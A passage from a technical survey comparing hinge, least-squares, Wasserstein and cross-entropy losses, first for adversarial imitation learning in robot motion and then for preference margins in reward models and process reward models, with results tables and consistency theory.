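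Their ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, cover the gradient penalty, the number of discriminators and the discriminator's inputs. None replaces hinge loss with cross-entropy while keeping everything else the same.

Hinge loss wasn't enough by itself in these experiments. Without the gradient penalty, the discriminators easily recognised the policy's movements, the reward stayed very low, and the policy learned hardly anything. Training also failed with one or eight discriminators. With 64, the discriminators became worse at detecting small errors, and Xu and Karamouzas chose 32 as a compromise.

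The hinge needs this help because its ideal score is always at one of two extremes. If the expert makes a movement with frequency p_E and the policy makes it with frequency p_π, the average hinge loss for a score s is p_E·max(0, 1 − s) + p_π·max(0, 1 + s). This is a straight line between −1 and 1, so the loss is lowest at +1 if the expert makes the movement more often and at −1 if the policy does. Both weak attempts in the earlier example would then get exactly −1, and the difference in reward between them would vanish.

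The intermediate scores that the policy needs must therefore come from limits on the discriminator. If the slope of the score never exceeds 1, movements scored +1 and −1 must be at least 2 apart in input space, and movements between them can receive intermediate scores. The gradient penalty enforces this limit only approximately, but it serves the same purpose for a neural network as Abbeel and Ng's cap on the weights did for a linear reward.

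### Least-squares and Wasserstein discriminators

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, short for Adversarial Motion Priors, chose a different remedy for saturation in the same year. Their least-squares loss, (s − 1)² for expert movements and (s + 1)² for the policy's, penalises scores for missing their target in either direction. They convert the score to a reward between 0 and 1:

r = max(0, 1 − 0.25(s − 1)²).

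A score of 1 earns the full reward, and scores of −1 or below earn nothing. A score of 3 also earns nothing, because the formula is symmetric around 1. The clipped hinge reward, by contrast, has the advantage of never falling as the score rises.

The ideal least-squares score is (p_E − p_π)/(p_E + p_π), which varies smoothly, unlike the ideal hinge score. It also flattens out when the policy is far from the expert, as the table shows.

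| How often each makes the movement | Ideal cross-entropy score | Ideal hinge score | Ideal least-squares score | Least-squares reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 3 times as often | 1.10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.938 |
| Policy 3 times as often | −1.10 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.438 |
| Policy 400 times as often | −5.99 | −1 | −0.995 | 0.005 |
| Policy 3,000 times as often | −8.01 | −1 | −0.999 | 0.001 |

Peng and colleagues trained characters to imitate 20 single clips, including a humanoid's back-flip, a dog's canter and a Tyrannosaurus's walk. A tracking method with a hand-designed reward had a lower error on 18 of them, usually by less than five centimetres. On the front-flip, the least-squares policy tended to shuffle forwards to avoid falling. These errors aren't comparable with Xu and Karamouzas's, because Peng and colleagues measured positions relative to the pelvis and aligned the timing first.

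Peng and colleagues didn't compare least-squares with cross-entropy or hinge loss either. Of the components they removed, they found the gradient penalty "the most vital". The two teams disagree about the discriminator's inputs. Peng and colleagues found that it needed velocities, because without them a character told to roll would hold a fixed pose on the ground. Xu and Karamouzas found that velocities made the policy's movements too easy to recognise. Their discriminator takes five frames as input and can infer velocity from them. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) later used the least-squares version on a real four-legged robot, with only 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd.

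Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison of losses in *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*. They carried a small four-legged robot, Solo 8, through each motion by hand and recorded only the movement of its body. Their method, WASABI, uses a Wasserstein loss, the policy's average score minus the expert's. When all scores lie between −1 and 1, this loss has the same gradient as hinge loss. Once a score is past its margin, hinge loss stops pushing it further, but Wasserstein loss continues.

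Li and colleagues limit the score's scale with weight regularisation and a gradient penalty. They then subtract a running average from the score and divide by its standard deviation to get the reward. The table gives their simulation results as distances from the demonstration, so lower is better.

| Task | Wasserstein | Least-squares | Robot standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 131.70 ± 16.44 | 155.31 ± 18.10 | 216.41 |
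| Wave | 247.29 ± 11.59 | 230.91 ± 5.95 | 460.15 |
| Stand up | 351.13 ± 88.60 | 678.21 ± 6.71 | 494.40 |
| Backflip | 477.43 ± 56.77 | 813.76 ± 19.75 | 877.74 |

Least-squares did slightly better on the wave, but it failed on the two hardest tasks, and its attempts to stand up ended further from the demonstration than a motionless robot. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lower limit on its reward, which gives all scores below −1 the same reward. Xu and Karamouzas's clip has the same limit. WASABI is therefore evidence against a bounded reward when the policy starts far from the expert, although Li and colleagues didn't test hinge loss. The loss also wasn't the only difference between the methods, because they tuned each one separately. For the backflip, the Wasserstein discriminator took 16 frames as input and the least-squares one took 2.

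Cross-entropy sometimes works better. Younes, Kijak and colleagues (2023), in *MAAIP*, trained pairs of simulated fighters using cross-entropy, a gradient penalty and GAIL's −log(1 − D) reward. When they switched to least-squares, the fighters interacted less convincingly and repeated the same few sequences more often. They judged this difference from the animations and reported no measurements of it. They suggest that least-squares regression is harder when each fighter's opponent keeps changing.

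### The sign of the reward

In single-answer chatbot training, adding a constant to every reward for the same prompt doesn't change the advantages. For a walking robot, it can change which behavior gets the most reward, because an episode often ends when the robot falls. If each frame's reward is −0.9, the total is −9 for falling after 10 frames and −90 for staying upright for 100, so the policy can get a higher total by falling quickly. Adding 1 to each frame's reward makes it +0.1, and staying upright longer then gives the higher total.

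*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) tested eight functions of the discriminator's output on six simulated control tasks. The table shows results for four of them, all with cross-entropy discriminators, a gradient penalty and policies trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Returns are normalised so that successful imitation scores about 1.

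| Task | D | −log(1 − D) | Raw logit | log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.106 | 1.101 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.895 | 0.966 | 0.324 | 0.020 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.099 | 1.101 | 1.105 | 1.104 |
| Hopper | 1.007 | 1.007 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Reacher | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.887 |
| Walker2d | 1.080 | 1.069 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

D and −log(1 − D), the two rewards that saturate when the policy is poor, worked on every task. The raw logit and log D failed on most tasks, even though they preserve differences between weak attempts. These two rewards succeeded on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length and so can't end early. In these experiments, the sign of the reward mattered more than saturation.

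A positive reward doesn't always lead to good performance. The function e^D, which gives at least 1 point for any movement, scored −0.008 on Ant. The training algorithm also matters, since the raw logit performed very well on BipedalWalker with TD3, a different reinforcement learning method.

Xu and Karamouzas's reward gives characters an incentive to fall, since weak attempts score close to −1 on every frame and a fall ends the episode. Their characters learned anyway, and shifting the reward's range to between 0 and 2 would remove the incentive. Li and colleagues, whose normalised reward can also be negative, add a large penalty for ending an episode early.

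Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) studied the question on a much larger scale in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks with randomly varied settings. They too found that −log(1 − D) had a large advantage when episodes varied in length. The advantage disappeared when they added a state for the time after an episode ends, so that stopping early no longer avoided the remaining rewards. With that correction, the raw logit worked best on every task whose demonstrations came from a trained agent.

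−log(1 − D) did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because it corresponds to a bounded measure of the difference between the policy and the expert. A simulated hand can't match every human movement exactly, and a bounded measure limits the penalty for each mismatch. That would support bounded objectives in general, but the study's main text doesn't list hinge loss among its options.

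Their results also suggest simpler ways to restrain a discriminator. On the four easiest tasks, policies did very well without any explicit regularisation. On harder tasks, regularisation helped, and dropout and weight decay, both standard in classification, often worked as well as a gradient penalty. Without a regulariser that acts inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was hundreds of times lower than the policy's. A cross-entropy discriminator that trains slowly may not become overconfident.

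### Losses in robot papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent robotics papers use all of these losses. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025), which trains a humanoid to walk to objects and reach for them, copies most of Xu and Karamouzas's training setup, including hinge loss, the gradient penalty, 32 discriminators and the clip to [−1, 1].

Least-squares loss remains common. *ADP* applies it to short windows of motion, and *RoboStriker* (2026) uses it for humanoid boxing. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) uses it for humanoid parkour, on the grounds that it provides smoother signals than cross-entropy and logarithmic rewards and that these signals don't saturate.

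Other teams have returned to cross-entropy and restrain it in other ways. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) combines it with a gradient penalty, weight decay and an extra penalty on the last layer's weights. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) presents Adversarial Motion Priors as a sigmoid classifier, although Peng and colleagues used least-squares, so you can't infer which loss a paper used from the name alone. *PDM* needs cross-entropy because its reward is the logarithm of how often one policy visits a state relative to another, which the cross-entropy logit estimates and a hinge score doesn't.

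*Push the Limit* (2026), on humanoid sprinting, uses a Wasserstein-type loss because it remains informative when the policy is far from the reference motion. It bounds the reward without hinge loss by passing the score s through tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The reward is exp(tanh(αs)) − e⁻¹, where α sets how quickly the score flattens, and it always lies between 0 and about 2.35. With negative rewards, the policy had learned to end episodes early, so keeping the reward above zero removes the incentive to fall.

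## The case for margins that follow the strength of the preference

A hinge loss with a single margin requires the same score gap for every pair, which can seem crude because some preferences are much stronger than others. Two pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, a widely used collection of human comparisons, illustrate the difference. In the first, a user asks for a singer's home address. The preferred response refuses, and the rejected one supplies an address. In the second, a user wants help with a running routine, and both responses ask what the user has in mind. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten Bradley-Terry reward models on this dataset in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. The average score gap was 9.16 for the first pair and 0.003 for the second.

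Supporters of variable margins want the reward model to learn how much better a response is, as well as which one is better. A label of "preferred" or "rejected" doesn't record the strength of the preference. A fixed margin also forces a gap between the scores of near-synonymous responses, a problem Mohri and Zhong warned about.

### Two pairs with the same gap

The additive-margin loss, −log σ(Δ − m), can use a different m for each pair. Suppose annotators rated one preferred response "significantly better" (m = 3) and another "negligibly better" (m = 0), and the model currently gives both pairs a score gap of Δ = 1.

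| | Significantly better, m = 3 | Negligibly better, m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −log σ(−2) = 2.127 | −log σ(1) = 0.313 |
| Push on the gap, σ(m − Δ) | σ(2) = 0.881 | σ(−1) = 0.269 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly and with the same score gap, but the first pair's gradient is 3.3 times as large. It stays larger until the first pair's gap is 3 more than the second's.

The margin can vary in hinge loss too, as Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich showed in 2006. Here the hinge losses would be 2 and 0, and the second pair would stop contributing as soon as the preferred response was ahead. The language-model experiments below all use additive margins, so they provide evidence about varying the margin but little about hinge loss.

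### Meta's experiment with Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and rated on a four-point scale how strongly they preferred their choice. Touvron and colleagues then trained the helpfulness reward model without a margin and with each of two margin schedules.

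| Schedule | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

They measured how often each model ranked held-out pairs the way the annotators had. The figures are percentages.

| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
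| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The small margins raised accuracy in every category, with the largest gain, 1.3 points, on the clearest pairs. Tripling the margins added only another 0.3 points there and lowered accuracy on the closest pairs by 0.7 points, so the average fell slightly. These effects are small, and the table doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. Touvron and colleagues still had reason to value the gain on the clearest pairs, because they considered accuracy on clearly different responses most important for improving the chatbot.

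The margins changed the scores much more visibly than the accuracy. Without a margin, the test set scores formed a single broad distribution. Adding margins moved them towards the extremes and split them into two clusters, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. One likely reason is that each response gets a single score, whatever it is compared with, so the easiest way to create wide gaps on many clear pairs is to give most good responses similar high scores and most bad ones similar low scores. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution, and recommended more work on calibrating rewards.

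The clear pairs, where the margin helped most, also became a smaller share of the data. Meta collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using newer versions of the chatbot as they became available. As the chatbot improved, annotators rated more pairs "negligibly better or unsure" and fewer "significantly better".

Meta removed the margin when it trained the reward model for Llama 3 in 2024, because the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta still collected strength ratings, but used them as a filter, training only on pairs in the top two categories. Those pairs would have had margins of 3 and 2 under the large schedule, so most of the variation in the margin would have disappeared anyway.

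### Estimating strength without ratings

Many preference datasets record only which response won. Several teams have tried to estimate how strong each preference was, and their methods differ in which pairs they train the reward model to separate most.

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) first asked GPT-4 to rate pairs from the HH dataset on a four-point scale like Meta's. Using these ratings as margins raised accuracy from 64.26% to 65.56% on the pairs GPT-4 had labelled and from 60.77% to 61.68% on the HH test set.

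Their main method needs no ratings. It calculates the average score gap in each batch and adds it as a margin, but only for pairs whose gap is below that average. If the average is 1.5, a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets a push of 0.73 instead of 0.38, while a pair with a gap of 2.5 keeps its ordinary push of 0.08. Adding a margin to the pairs that the model separates least is nearly the reverse of Meta's approach, which gave the largest margins to pairs that people found clearly different.

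It nevertheless improved accuracy in all 30 combinations of five base models and six datasets. The average gains were:

| Base model | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 2.1 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 0.5 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.9 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 1.1 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 0.4 |

Half of the smallest model's total gain comes from a single jump of 6.3 points on HH. Many of the other differences are small for test sets of this size. One set has 952 pairs, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than any one result. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off in larger models.

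Wang and colleagues estimate a pair's strength as its average score gap across their ten reward models, which they trained on the same data in different random orders. To check this, they had GPT-4 label a validation set and compared its choices with the original labels in groups of 500 pairs. The two agreed on 95.6% of the strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and only 16.4% of the weakest pairs, where the average gap was negative. The estimate therefore identifies many probable labelling errors. About a quarter of the training pairs had negative strengths, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

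They then used the preference strength as the margin. The formula in the paper subtracts it outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, but this is probably a misprint. Adding the margin to all the data improved validation accuracy, according to their training curves. On the strongest 10% of pairs it helped only a little, since those gaps were already large. Label smoothing helped more there, because it stopped the training loss from dropping almost to zero while the model learned superficial patterns.

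### A margin from the model's own language predictions

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, developed the Act-Adaptive Margin for chatbots that play fictional characters. Their reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next word, alongside the one that produces a score. For each pair, the margin is

m = (prediction loss on the rejected response) − (prediction loss on the preferred response).

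If the loss is 42 on the rejected response and 40 on the preferred one, the margin is 2, and a pair with a score gap of 1 gets a push of 0.73 instead of the 0.27 it would get without a margin. The preferred response therefore needs a larger lead in score when it is easier for the model to predict. Fang and colleagues treat the difference in loss as a measure of the model's confidence in the label. As written, the formula sums the loss over all the words in a response, so a longer rejected response would also increase the margin. Fang and colleagues also add a small language-modelling term to the training loss so that the reward model doesn't lose its ability to play the characters.

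They trained two reward models using Qwen2.5-7B, one to judge knowledge of the character and the other to judge the character's appeal, each with fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs. The table shows percentage agreement with human labels, averaged over characters from the training data and new characters.

| Training method | Knowledge | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| Adaptive margin only | 65.0 | 61.5 |
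| Adaptive margin and language-modelling term | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Both, plus self-training on extra data | 69.4 | 68.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 13 points includes the effect of the extra data. The margin alone accounts for 8.5 and 6.4 points, far more than Meta found. But the Bradley-Terry models were only slightly better than chance, so there was much more room for improvement.

Better ranking also improved the chatbot. Fang and colleagues used the reward models to supply training signals for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. On a role-playing benchmark called CharacterEval, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot averaged 3.25 before this training, 3.26 with the Bradley-Terry reward model and 3.58 with the adaptive margin and no self-training. Because DPO learns from pairs, this comparison mainly tests whether the reward model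 puts responses in the right order.

They also trained general-purpose reward models on a public set of 80,000 comparisons. JudgeBench tests difficult judgements in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Training method | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 87.4 | 66.8 |
| Margins rated by GPT-4o | 88.2 | 66.2 |
| Act-Adaptive Margin | 90.5 | 68.1 |

The average score on JudgeBench rose, but the mathematics score fell from 85.7% to 75.0% while the coding score rose from 59.5% to 66.7%. The language-modelling term may explain part of the advantage over GPT-4o's margins.

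These gains may not all come from matching the margin to the strength of the preference. The Act-Adaptive Margin tends to be largest when the model already finds the preferred response more plausible, while Qin and colleagues add a margin when the gap is small, yet both improve accuracy. Like Meta's schedule, both also push harder to separate the scores of many pairs, which might help even if the margins were poorly matched to the pairs. A constant margin of the same average size would therefore be a better control than no margin.

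### Margins between steps of a solution

Process reward models score each step of a solution, such as a line of algebra. The usual training method labels each step correct or incorrect and applies single-item cross-entropy to it. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, argue that this method ignores how the steps are related. They want a step's score to estimate its Q-value, which they define as the log-odds of eventually reaching the right answer after taking that step.

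They assume that a good solver will usually follow a correct step with another correct one, and is much more likely to reach the right answer after a correct step than after a mistake. Q-values should then rise with each correct step, fall with each wrong one, and differ sharply between the two groups. To check this, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model complete partial solutions 32 times each. It generally reached the right answer more than half the time after correct steps and less than 15% of the time after wrong ones, a gap of at least 1.7 in log-odds.

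Their loss for each correct step t is

−log [ e^(s_t) / ( Σ e^(s_c) + Σ e^(s_w + m) ) ],

averaged over the correct steps. The first sum runs over the correct steps up to and including t, plus a starting point with a score of zero, and the second runs over all the wrong steps. With only one correct and one wrong step, and without the starting point, the fraction becomes σ(s_c − s_w − m), the familiar additive margin. The loss asks for a lead of m between correct and wrong steps, but only for the right order among correct steps. It is a simple version of a strength-based margin, with two levels instead of Meta's four.

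Li and Li tested the reward models by using them to choose one of 128 solutions to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The table shows what percentage of the chosen solutions were correct, for solutions written by three models.

| Margin | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 43.8 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
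| 8 | 44.6 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 39.0 |

Cross-entropy, trained on slightly more data, scored 42.0%, 37.0% and 39.8%. Without a margin, the ranking loss did worse than cross-entropy for two of the three solution writers, so most of its advantage there came from the margin. Margins from 2 to 8 worked fairly well. At 16, the requirement for a wide lead overwhelmed the ordering among correct steps. In the main experiment, which used the full training set, the best result was 51.4% with a margin of 2, compared with 39.8% for cross-entropy.

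A later replication found a smaller advantage. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward model that reads a solution both forwards and backwards. As baselines, they trained ordinary forward-reading models with cross-entropy, squared error and Li and Li's ranking loss with a margin of 4. The models trained with the ranking loss chose better solutions than those trained with cross-entropy in 17 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 2.7 points over all 18.

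However, the largest gain in the original paper nearly disappeared in Zhang and colleagues' results. For solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Li and Li's results average 47.8% with a margin of 4 and 41.8% with cross-entropy, across choices among 8 to 128 solutions. Zhang and colleagues used a similar 7-billion-parameter base model and the same candidate solutions, and got 40.6% and 40.2%, respectively. Squared error, which has no margin, also beat the ranking loss in 7 of the 18 comparisons, including 5 of the 6 with that base model.

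The ranking loss was worse at finding the first mistake in a solution. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which experts marked the errors. The table shows F1 scores, which combine accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

| Problems | Cross-entropy, forward | Ranking loss, forward | Cross-entropy, both directions | Ranking loss, both directions |
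|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.8 | 43.0 | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| MATH | 37.7 | 28.6 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.3 | 9.5 | 32.9 | 18.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 19.9 |

An example from Li and Li suggests a possible reason. A solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 goes wrong at its fourth step. The ranking model's estimated probability of success falls from 0.482 to 0.004 there, while the cross-entropy model's falls only from 0.848 to 0.628. The ranking model therefore makes the error much more obvious to someone comparing the steps. But it gives the first step, which is correct, only 0.424, so a cutoff of 0.5 would flag that step as the mistake despite the large drop at the fourth.

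### When the strength ratings are wrong

Like labels, strength ratings can be wrong, and margins based on them carry those errors into the scores. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B. Plain Bradley-Terry training on these labels settles at a score gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41. If all 100 also mark their own choice "significantly better", and training uses a margin of 3, the gap settles at about 2.3. That is more than five times as large, even though the annotators are split the same way.

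A margin also increases the effect of a reversed label with a high rating. Once the model scores the worse response 2 points higher, the gradient that widens this gap has a magnitude of 0.12 under plain Bradley-Terry and 0.73 with a margin of 3.

Meta's schedule limits this risk by giving the largest margins to pairs on which annotators agree most often. Touvron and colleagues report higher agreement on clearly different responses, and the margin is zero for the least certain category. The schedule works only if annotators' ratings track how reliable their choices are.

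Ensemble strengths should offer more protection, since a suspicious label can get a negative margin. For one pair about studying for a test, the ten models preferred the rejected response by an average of 5.86. Inside the sigmoid, a margin of −5.86 would reduce the push when the two scores are tied from 0.5 to 0.003, but the remaining push would still be toward the suspicious label. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the reward model with margins alone still overfitted to noisy labels, much as the baseline did. Softening the suspicious labels made performance more stable, and so did reversing them, with or without a margin.

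The difference persisted when they trained policies with PPO and removed the KL penalty to expose any instability. Late in training, the policy's distance from its starting point rose rapidly and erratically with both the baseline and the margin-only reward models, so the margin had neither caused the noise problem nor solved it. With the three reward models that had corrected or softened labels, the distance rose steadily.

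Li and Li found a similar limit to using finer detail about preference strength. Their training labels automatically mark every step after the first mistake as wrong, even if some of those steps are sound. A version of their loss that also ranked the wrong steps against one another, in line with their theory, did worse than one that didn't. With a margin of 4, its accuracy was 40.2%, 34.8% and 46.0% for the three solution generators, compared with 44.6%, 37.4% and 48.2% without the extra ranking.

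Ratings from a language model have had mixed results. They helped in Qin and colleagues' experiment but lowered JudgeBench accuracy in Fang and colleagues'. Margins based on rating differences also did worse than plain Bradley-Terry in Xie and colleagues' tests. Subtracting an unscaled rating difference assumes that one rating point equals one unit of log-odds, so even accurate ratings could produce margins of the wrong size.

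## The case for cross-entropy: scores that record how strong a preference is

A reward model can learn the strength of a preference without any strength ratings, as long as people sometimes disagree. The preference for response A over response B is weak if 55 of 100 raters share it and strong if 95 do. Cross-entropy turns this split into a score gap, while hinge loss keeps only which response most raters preferred. This is the main theoretical argument for cross-entropy, but it rests on assumptions that often don't hold for preference data.

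### What each loss learns from a divided vote

Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer A to B, the training data contain unlimited votes, and the model can set the score gap Δ freely. The average Bradley-Terry loss is then

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

Its slope is σ(Δ) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = p, or

Δ = log(p/(1 − p)).

The gap settles at the log-odds of the preference.

The average pairwise hinge loss is p·max(0, m − Δ) + (1 − p)·max(0, m + Δ). When the gap Δ is between −m and m, this simplifies to m − (2p − 1)Δ, a straight line that falls as Δ grows if p is above one half. When Δ exceeds m, only the dissenting votes contribute, and the loss rises. Minimizing the loss therefore sets the gap to m for every p between one half and 1.

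For comparison, *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) derives the score that minimizes the expected squared hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ)², for single items with a margin of 1. The same algebra gives an optimal score gap of 2p − 1 for pairs.

| Raters who prefer A | Bradley-Terry gap | Hinge gap, m = 1 | Squared hinge gap, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.1 |
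| 75% | 1.10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1 | 0.9 |

Squared hinge loss also stops widening the score gap at the margin, but it still records how strong a preference is. Plain hinge loss doesn't, because its slope is constant below the margin. When annotators disagree about a pair, the majority's labels outweigh the minority's by the same amount at every gap up to the margin, so the gap grows to the margin however large the majority is.

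### What the reward loses

Suppose a chatbot can add a joke to its answers. On two prompts, 55% of raters prefer the answer with the joke. The third prompt comes from someone whose father has just died, and 95% prefer the answer without it. With hinge gaps of 1, joking on all three prompts changes the total reward by 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, so a policy that can only joke everywhere or nowhere learns to joke. With Bradley-Terry gaps, the change is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2.94 = −2.54, so the same policy learns not to joke.

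This kind of trade-off comes up constantly in training a policy, because one set of parameters produces the answers to every prompt. If the reward gap is the same for a near-tie and a near-unanimous preference, the trade-off can be scored only by the number of wins and losses.

Cross-entropy measures how reliably people choose A over B, which is often, but not always, a good stand-in for how much better A is. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, so the log-odds are large even though the difference matters little. A 60% vote could also mean that everyone has a slight preference, or that 60% feel strongly one way and 40% strongly the other. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different types of annotator behind the data, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

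### Three responses at once

Each response has a single score, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Each preference has odds of 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that about 69% prefer A to C. If they do, score gaps of 0.405, 0.405 and 0.811 match all three percentages exactly.

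Hinge loss with a margin of 1 runs into a conflict here. Each pair on its own would settle at a gap of 1, but if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C. Let a be the gap from A to B and b the gap from B to C, and give the three pairs equal weight. As long as all the gaps lie between −1 and 1, the total loss is

3 − 0.2a − 0.2b − 0.385(a + b) = 3 − 0.585(a + b).

The total depends only on the sum a + b. It falls until the sum reaches 1, then rises because the gap from A to C has passed its margin.

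| Gap A to B | Gap B to C | Gap A to C | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.415 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.415 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.415 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.523 |
| 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.811 | 2.526 |

Any non-negative split of the 1 between the two gaps gives the same loss, including one that ties A with B. If training starts from three equal scores, gradient descent finds the even split, but only because the updates to B's score cancel.

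A small change in the votes makes the result worse. If 70% of raters prefer B to C, so that about 78% prefer A to C, the loss is lowest at a single point, a = 0 and b = 1. The whole gap falls between B and C, where raters agree more than they do on A and B, and A ties with B even though 60% of raters prefer A. Unlimited data wouldn't break the tie, because the tie minimizes the loss. For the same votes, the Bradley-Terry gaps are 0.405 between A and B and 0.847 between B and C.

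### What the consistency theorems guarantee

A loss is consistent if minimizing its expected value also minimizes the error rate. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, proved that pairwise hinge loss is inconsistent for ranking. They measure ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Their proof uses three items with different chances of being good. Chances of 40%, 45% and 60%, for example, meet their conditions. With a margin of 1, the scores that minimize the expected hinge loss for these items are 0, 0 and 1, so the 40% and 45% items tie.

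Gao and Zhou also proved that a pairwise loss is consistent if it is convex and differentiable, never rises as the gap grows, and has a negative slope at a gap of zero. Cross-entropy and squared hinge meet these conditions, as does a hinge whose corner has been rounded even slightly. Ordinary hinge loss does not, because it isn't differentiable at its corner at m. A barely rounded corner would separate tied items by only a tiny gap, though, so the scores would put the items in the right order but wouldn't show how strong the preference is.

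Their result for noise-free labels is more favourable to hinge loss. If every item is always good or always bad, plain hinge is also consistent. Its excess ranking error is then at most its excess loss, while the bound for cross-entropy is about 1.44 times its excess loss. The argument for cross-entropy therefore depends on disagreement in the labels, and it is weak where a checker or an infallible judge supplies them.

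The argument also concerns pairs, whereas Bartlett and colleagues studied single items, each with its own score, so the targets can't conflict. They call a loss classification-calibrated if forcing a score to have the wrong sign always raises the expected loss. Single-item hinge loss meets this condition. Its best score is always at one of two extremes, as with the imitation-learning discriminators, so it gives the right class but no probability. Its guarantee is also tighter than that of squared hinge. An excess loss of 0.01 limits the excess error rate to 1 percentage point for hinge and 10 percentage points for squared hinge. These results give no reason to avoid hinge loss for a reward model that only has to sort answers into good and bad.

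All these guarantees assume that the model can represent any scoring function. Mohri and Zhong object that neural networks can't, and their negative theorem about nearly indistinguishable responses applies to cross-entropy as well as hinge. The consistency theorems describe the scores that minimize each loss, but don't show that a particular network will learn them.

### Preferences that no scores can match

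In Gao and Zhou's setting, Bradley-Terry scores always exist because the log-odds that an item is good can serve as its score. Such scores may not exist for human preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the log-odds of preferences may not be differences between scores.

Suppose that, as before, 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, but 95% prefer A to C. This could happen if B has one more minor flaw than A, and C has one more than B, because many raters may overlook one flaw but notice two. No three Bradley-Terry scores can produce these percentages. Fitting the model with equal weight on each pair gives score gaps of about 0.86, 0.86 and 1.72, which imply preferences of 70%, 70% and 85%. The order is right, but the model overstates the two 60% preferences and understates the 95% one.

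Preferences can also form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, A may beat B on accuracy, B may beat C on clarity, and C may beat A on tone. If each of these preferences has 60% support, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if people had no preference.

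Gao and Zhou mention earlier work by Duchi and colleagues in which models ordered items according to a weighted graph of preferences. Cross-entropy was inconsistent in that broader setting too. Cross-entropy scores are log-odds only when the preferences fit, or nearly fit, the model.

### One vote per pair

The more practical objection is that most datasets record a single vote for each pair. If the network is flexible enough to treat every pair separately, the best fit is p = 1 for every pair, which requires infinite log-odds and therefore an infinite score gap. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) makes this point about both reward models and direct preference training.

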